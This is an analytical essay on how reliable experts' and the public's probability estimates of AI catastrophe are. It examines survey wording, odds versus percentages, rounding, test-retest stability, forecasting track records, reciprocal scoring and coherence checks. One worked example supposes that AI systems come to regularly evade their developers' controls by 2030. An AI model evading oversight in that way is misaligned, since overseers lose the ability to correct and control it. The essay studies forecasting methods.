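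Shares of respondents vary less than medians. According to a passage IFLScience quotes from the 2023 paper, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10%. This must mean 10% or more, because if most people had answered above 10% to one version, its median couldn't have been 10%. On a separate question about how good or bad human-level AI would be, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. This category is at least as broad as extinction, yet a slightly smaller share gave it at least 10%.

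Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that promotes concern about it. The national security officials in Friedman's study did tend to believe whatever statement they read. All three versions of AI Impacts' extinction question name the disaster, so comparing them can't reveal a bias they share.

Wording has a much larger effect on when researchers expect powerful AI. In the 2024 round, the median date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The two questions sound similar, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers don't know why the answers are 56 years apart. Estimates of catastrophe by a certain date depend on when such machines arrive, so the discrepancy is a problem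 for them too.

Some changes in question format matter less. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have experiences such as feeling or perceiving. Some people gave a probability for a given date, and others gave a date for a given probability. Once a curve was fitted to each person's answers, the results didn't differ significantly between the two formats. The raw answers did differ in places. AI researchers asked about the year 2100 gave a median chance of 70%, but those asked when the chance would reach 90% also gave 2100. The second group couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

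As expected, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The study counted at least a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters using a narrower definition had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%.

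If the 18 risks in the Delphi survey were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. It could be as low as 10% if either all 18 happened or none did. Because the overall probability depends on how the risks are related, researchers who want a single figure have to ask respondents for it directly.

### Percentages and odds

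The most serious evidence against the numbers comes from a follow-up to the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the 912 college graduates for percentages. It later showed respondents from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave the chance of extinction by 2100 in the form "1 in X".

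The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2% when respondents answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times smaller, when they answered in odds. With a world population of eight billion, the first figure implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. An official would support expensive precautions based on the first figure but might not even discuss the risk based on the second.

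A likely explanation is that many of these people thought extinction from AI was extremely unlikely but possible, and had no particular number in mind. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks like the natural way to say this. People usually see "1 in X" odds for lotteries and lightning strikes, where "extremely unlikely" means one in a million or less. Some tournament participants, mostly superforecasters, gave extinction risks of exactly 0%. If they meant a tiny chance, they too were using a number to mean "extremely unlikely".

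The experiment changed two things at once, because the people who answered in odds also saw the examples. Examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes or a newborn becoming president, could lower estimates in any format. Researchers could separate the effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Until they do, we know that the procedure changes the answers enormously, but not whether the odds format or the examples are responsible.

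The change of format did preserve some information. The next table compares the medians for extinction from AI with those for extinction from any cause.

| Who answered | Any cause, by 2100 | AI, by 2100 | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| College graduates, odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
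| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |

The share attributed to AI stays between 38% and 50%, even though the estimates differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. These shares are crude, because they come from dividing one median by another, and the group of experts wasn't quite the same in both columns. Still, the public seems to have had a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other threats but almost no idea how large those threats are.

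Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. But the follow-up tested only the public, and even a much weaker effect could matter. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

People who give probabilities in surveys favour round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a lot. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and 48 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If three people change from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, although the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

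Between AI Impacts' last two rounds, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the researchers combined all three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A different sample of the same size could easily have put most people below 10%, so the doubled median may exaggerate the change and is a poor summary of how much AI researchers' views shifted.

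In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Other researchers call the resulting surplus of 50% answers the "fifty-fifty blip". Mandel and Irwin found it in their experiment with NATO's scale, reported in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021).

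Even a small share of such answers could distort a survey about AI. Suppose a tenth of the people in AI Impacts' combined sample said 50% because they had no idea. Their answers would account for 5 percentage points of the sample's 18.2% mean. Without them, the mean would be 14.7%, the share of people giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to 46%, and the median would drop below 10%. The true proportion could be much smaller or larger.

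Economists have developed ways to deal with rounding. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used each person's pattern of rounding across many questions to replace each answer with a range. If someone uses only multiples of ten, for example, her "10%" could stand for anything from 5% to 15%. If she also uses figures such as 3% and 12%, her "10%" probably stands for a narrower range. AI Impacts asks researchers for several probabilities, so it could apply this method to its own data.

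A more direct method is to ask people how precise their numbers are. Pamela Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari did this in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), a study of older Americans' expectations about dementia and long-term care. They let people say whether their percentage was exact or rounded, or whether they had a range in mind. Nearly half had a range in mind, and almost a third of the others had rounded. If so many people have only a range for dementia, a familiar illness with plenty of statistics, most people probably don't have an exact figure for AI catastrophe.

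### The same people asked twice

A survey repeated every year or so with different people can't show whether any one person's answer is stable. The simplest test would be to ask people for their estimate, wait a few weeks, and ask again. No published study of AI catastrophe seems to have done this. The Harvard survey comes closest, but its participants heard an hour of argument before they were asked again.

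Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. Of the 89 who answered both times, 61% chose the same range, 33% moved up and 7% moved down.

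| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Same range | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 52% | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

People who knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, which is roughly what resilience looks like in practice. Their initial estimates were no higher or lower than the newcomers'. The newcomers also became more confident, so those who had just changed their estimates would probably have sounded surer of their new numbers than of their old ones.

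The speaker and the interviewer ran the survey themselves, so some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with them. The answer ranges were also wide: a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change, while a move from 4% to 6% would count as an increase. And since the median answer before the talk was already 40–60%, the results provide little evidence about how stable people's estimates are near 2%.

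Field also asked people the same questions before and after they read one of four short passages. The passages included an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. People's agreement with Field's statements barely changed, and he couldn't show that any passage had an effect. But his five-point agreement scale was too coarse to reveal small changes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

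Participants in the tournament had four months and a reason to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The estimates were therefore stable under much more pressure than an hour's talk. But 3% and 0.38% can't both be right, so at least one group held to a wrong estimate. The institute later checked the groups' answers to short-term questions and found them about equally accurate overall, so the check doesn't show which group was wrong.

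### Telling 2% from 15%, and 15% from 17%

The more a person's answers vary from day to day, the less finely they can divide the probability scale. Suppose the odds people give are typically within a factor of two of their settled view. Someone whose settled view is 15% will then usually answer between 8% and 26%, and someone whose settled view is 2% will usually answer between 1% and 4%. If both answer once, and their errors follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the first person will give the higher number about 99 times in 100.

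If his settled view is 17% instead, he will give the higher number only about 56 times in 100, little better than chance. For him to do so 95 times in 100, each of them would have to repeat their answers to within about one percentage point. Nobody has measured how much people's estimates of AI catastrophe actually vary when they repeat them. But even among Harvard audience members who already knew a great deal about the subject or called themselves experts, about a quarter changed to a different range within an hour.

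When people have studied AI risk and think in percentages, it is reasonable to treat answers of 2% and 15% as different opinions, but not answers of 15% and 17%. For members of the public who haven't thought about the risk before, even 2% is doubtful as a number, since they might have said one in a million if asked for odds.

A group's median estimate can be more stable than its members' individual estimates because their day-to-day errors partly cancel out. In a survey of more than a thousand researchers, chance can move the median to a neighbouring round number, such as from 5% to 10%, but is unlikely to move it from 2% to 15%. Comparisons between different surveys are much less reliable. Different samples or questions could explain the gap between the medians of 2% and about 15% for the American public as easily as a difference in opinion could.

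A group median also can't distinguish 15% from 17%, because so few people answer 17%. A mean can do better, at least in principle. When Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers about subjective experience in existing systems, the answers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With a similar spread and 1,300 people in each of two surveys, a two-point difference between the means would be more than twice its standard error, so it probably wouldn't be due to chance. AI Impacts' mean rose by about that much between 2023 and 2024. But the same rise would occur if 5 in every 100 researchers changed their answer from 5% to 50%, and some of them might choose 50% because they no longer thought they knew the answer.

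## Estimates that no outcome will check

A person can give the same estimate for years and still be wrong. With most forecasts the outcome eventually shows this, but with AI catastrophe, whether it does depends on the question. A forecast of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 can be scored in 2031 if none has happened. It can also be scored after a catastrophe with survivors, although they might disagree about whether AI caused it. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. A figure with no date, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, can never be shown to be too high, because the catastrophe could still happen later.

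### What a quiet outcome shows

The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave an outcome measures how strongly it favours one over the other. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 and another gives 15%, they give 98% and 85% to there being no catastrophe. If none happens, the ratio is 0.98/0.85, or 1.15 to 1 in favour of the first. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the first a 54% chance of being right.

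Raising the ratio to 20 to 1 would take about 21 independent periods without a catastrophe. If each period lasted five years, they would span more than a century, and AI would change too much in that time for anyone to treat them as repetitions of one experiment.

| Estimates for the same date | If nothing happens | If a catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 15% | 1.15 to 1 for the lower | 7.5 to 1 for the higher |
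| 2% and 50% | 2 to 1 for the lower | 25 to 1 for the higher |
| 50% and 95% | 10 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |
| 2% and 99.99% | 9,800 to 1 for the lower | 50 to 1 for the higher |

The Cosmos Institute essay claims that no outcome could settle whether 95% or 50% was right. This is true of estimates without a date. But if both estimates were for a catastrophe by the same date, and that date passed without one, the result would favour 50% by 10 to 1. Such a result can discredit very high estimates, but it barely distinguishes between low ones, and Hinton, Amodei and most surveyed experts give low estimates.

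The evidence is weaker still when the forecasts extend to distant dates. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and another at 15%, each spread evenly over the next 75 years. Five years without a catastrophe would then favour the first estimate by only 1.01 to 1. If the second person expects the danger to come from systems not yet built, he may assign almost none of his 15% to those five years, and a lack of catastrophe in that time would hardly count against his estimate.

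### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

We could instead check whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is hopeless, using a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

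F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias from a track record.

The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different sets of events. G goes wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Each forecaster's average also depends on luck with all the other questions, such as how many 50% events they happened to face, and this luck affects the averages far more than G's error does.

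If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts whenever the true chance is above 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider this case, so the formulas below are a reworking of their example, not their own result. Call G's floor *ε*, here 0.01. Averaged over all questions, the floor worsens G's log score by about *ε*²/4, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about *ε*²/4. For the Brier score, the average loss is *ε*³/3 and the variance about *ε*⁴/3. The number of questions needed is the variance divided by the square of the average loss, times *z*², where *z* is 1.645 for a 95% chance:

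Log score: *N* ≈ 4*z*²/*ε*²

Brier score: *N* ≈ 3*z*²/*ε*²

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figures | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for each forecaster, calculated in full | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

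Their rough figures were, if anything, too low for the case they describe. But a tournament consisting only of unlikely events could expose G with about a thousand questions, of which about five would come true. The last row is approximate because so few of the events happen that the scores are skewed. Still, a thousand questions is realistic, especially for AI forecasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of bias undetectable.

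The shorter test still doesn't check estimates of AI catastrophe. It detects a forecaster who exaggerates every small risk, but one who misjudges only the risk of AI catastrophe, in either direction, would pass. The test also needs a thousand questions that require the same judgement as AI catastrophe, and the critics' argument began with the lack of comparable cases. Finally, F knows the true probabilities. Two real forecasters would both make mistakes, so it would take more questions to detect G's particular fault.

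Narayanan and Kapoor add that the log score encourages forecasters to give higher estimates of small risks, because it penalizes underestimating them far more than overestimating them. They think an unsure forecaster should therefore report the higher end of his range. But his expected score is best if he reports the average of the probabilities he is considering, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

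### Skill carried over from other questions

If we can't test forecasters on AI catastrophe, perhaps we can use their record on other questions to decide whom to trust. That would require forecasting skill to last over decades and carry over from one subject to another.

Evidence about forecasts that far ahead is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old predictions are often too vague to judge, and even precise ones can be impossible to check, for instance because a government agency no longer collects the figures. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts but found it hard to learn from the results for some of the same reasons.

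A small study avoided the problem by asking precise questions and waiting. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Participants estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged whether various borders would change. The study counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their work. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score from assigning every case a probability equal to the share of cases that did change, which nobody could have known in advance.

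| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did well even 25 years ahead. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The others' averages were 52% and 13%. Being a specialist made no difference on borders.

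These results show that forecasting 25 years ahead isn't always hopeless, but there are good reasons not to rely on them heavily. The nuclear scores depend on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that when a country that went nuclear within 25 years is compared with one that didn't, specialists had given the first the higher probability about 97% of the time. It suggests that most of the questions were easy or these specialists were unusually gifted, and probably both.

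The answer scale is a bigger limitation for estimates of AI catastrophe. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were instructed to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who thought the chance was 2% had to answer 0%, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could distinguish 2% from 4% when forecasting 25 years ahead.

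The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. That question is much more like the one about AI.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack occurred by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. But 25 years without one favour an estimate of 11% over one of 18% by only 1.09 to 1. If there had been a nuclear war in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse scores. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, because a sudden disaster will always discredit the best forecasters if they had dismissed the risk more firmly than everyone else. The specialists' record doesn't help with the longer periods either, because the two groups give nearly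 the same estimates for those.

The Cosmos Institute essay says that good forecasters become well calibrated on questions with short time horizons, a history of similar events and a chance to correct their mistakes. The nuclear results suggest that a short horizon isn't always necessary. They don't show that forecasters can do without a history of similar events, because the specialists had decades of weapons programmes to study and there is no comparable history for superintelligent AI. The results on borders also support the critics, since even people who had written about secession and border disputes were no more accurate for it.

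Tetlock and colleagues reply to sceptics in general that giving good forecasters no extra weight would require certainty that the past is no longer a guide. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims a track record is worthless, but it doesn't settle whether a track record should count for a lot or almost nothing.

### Near-term questions about AI

A forecasting record on AI should be more relevant than one on borders or bombs. On the 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

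| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

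Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Unlike the quiet outcomes, this would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but all four could follow from a single mistake about how fast AI would improve. If we count that mistake once, the ratio falls to roughly between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The superforecasters also did better than the experts on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

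Forecasters can be wrong about the speed of AI progress without being wrong about its danger. Even if superforecasters quadrupled their median of 0.38%, roughly as they did when told to assume transformative AI by 2070, they would reach only about 1.5%, half the experts' 3%. The remaining disagreement must be about what such systems would do and whether people could control them, questions that mathematics benchmarks don't settle.

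The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so we can't use short-term accuracy in this tournament to decide between 0.38% and 3%.

Skill may still matter despite the lack of a correlation. With at most 169 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions are a poor measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Forecasting Research Institute staff also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. On AI catastrophe, a rule that always predicted no change would score perfectly until a catastrophe occurred.

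More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor object much less to questions like these than to p(doom). They think a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on further ones. But they worry that questions clear enough to score may not measure what we want to know. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate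 exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

A forecaster can at least connect an estimate that can't be checked to one that can. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that, by 2030, AI systems will regularly evade their developers' controls. If they do, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and if they don't, at 5%. Her estimate today must then be 15%, because 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. In 2030 we could score the 40% and check whether she revised her estimate of catastrophe as she said she would. This partly answers the Cosmos Institute essay's objection that nothing short of the catastrophe could correct such estimates. But the 30% and the 5% would still be judgements that no outcome had tested.

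### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Tournament organisers also need a way to reward careful answers to questions that won't resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

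Forecasters could also win by all putting in equally little effort. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win the prize as long as they agree. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, they have to work hard too to match her estimate.

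A more general model describes what a forecaster gains from reporting *f*:

*U* = −*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here *θ* is the truth, *f̄* is the average of everyone's reports and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The weight *α* measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and *π* how much they care about matching the others. Each forecaster sees independent evidence that is correct on average and becomes more reliable with more effort. That evidence is then their best guide to both the truth and the others' reports, so they do best by reporting honestly.

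The conclusion depends on the evidence being correct on average. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's estimates, so they would still win prizes if everyone's evidence pointed to a figure ten times too high. Their agreement is a sign of truth only when their errors are independent.

#### Two tests of the method

In the first test, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that $100 prizes would go to those with the best Brier scores (the Brier group), to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or to the winners of a lottery (the lottery group). On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34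 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which included participants' high and low estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

In the experiment, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked almost as well as predicting the actual outcomes. But anyone can look up past temperatures and oil prices, and participants could expect the superforecasters to use similar information. The experiment doesn't show what people do when little such information is available.

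The second test used questions that couldn't be fully checked against outcomes. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. The teams couldn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although real orders were often less strict than the one in the question.

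The forecasters' estimates of total deaths could be checked against the outcome, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and deaths had already reached nearly 317,000 by late September. The group's agreement about which policies would work best didn't prevent a large shared error about the size of the epidemic. The college graduates' answers in percentages and in odds had the same weakness.

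Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey, 7 said they had sometimes given figures that differed from what they believed, by about 15% on average.

#### Applying the method to extinction

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-term threats, where feedback is slow. They also propose that forecasters predict one another's opinions on which questions, explanations and precautions are most useful. They argue that even if the gains in information were modest and reached only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be enormous. But the same would be true of almost any small improvement when the stakes are this high, so the argument is little help in judging how well the method works.

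Narayanan and Kapoor accept the results on COVID-19 but doubt that they extend to AI. The method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that people have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor think more effort may not help with AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence to find. People can also now guess one another's answers more easily by looking up the medians from the 2022 tournament.

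Suppose the model above also includes a published median that is as reliable as each person's own evidence. Someone who cares only about the truth would weight the two equally. If everyone cares four times as much about matching the others as about being right, the best strategy is to give the published median five-sixths of the weight and one's own evidence only a sixth. A second tournament could then produce figures close to those of the first, and observers might mistake this for independent confirmation.

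Organisers could reduce this problem by asking new questions, to which nobody has seen earlier answers, or by collecting private estimates before announcing the prize. Neither method would remove errors that everybody shares.

### Consistency among a person's own estimates

Unlike reciprocal scoring, which compares people with one another, a coherence check compares one person's estimates with each other. It is the only one of these substitutes that tests estimates of AI catastrophe directly without waiting for any event.

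Some checks are simple, such as whether someone gives extinction a higher chance than catastrophe. Others concern time. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance each year compounds to 63% over a century. People who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

By the same formula, Hubinger's 10% within a decade becomes 65% within a century. He needn't accept the second number, because he may think the danger will pass once people learn to control AI or the most dangerous period ends. But then he is also making a claim about when the risk will fall, which others can question. The AI experts' median of 3% by 2100 would be only about 0.4% per decade if the risk were constant. An expert who expects most of the risk in the 2030s should give a much higher figure for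 that decade.

Some evidence suggests that people can reason this way. In the long-range study, forecasters' 10- and 25-year answers differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what the formula predicted from their 5-year answers, and by 10 points from what simple addition predicted. Tetlock and colleagues cite the nuclear specialists to suggest that more coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This support is weak because a regression showed no significant difference between specialists and others in how closely they followed the formula. The formula may also be the wrong standard when risk changes over time.

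Coherence checks can find mistakes, but the critics are right that a person can pass all of them with almost any number. This is the Cosmos Institute essay's main reply to defenders of subjective probability. Someone can change her story about how AI might cause a disaster, raise her estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and remain consistent.

Coherence is a useful but limited test of the nuclear war forecasts. The specialists' average of 5% for ten years compounds to 12% over 25 years and 40% over a hundred, close to the averages they gave, 11% and 40%. But a forecaster who started from 1% for ten years could be just as consistent by saying 2.5% and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk between 1997 and 2022 may have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear attack.
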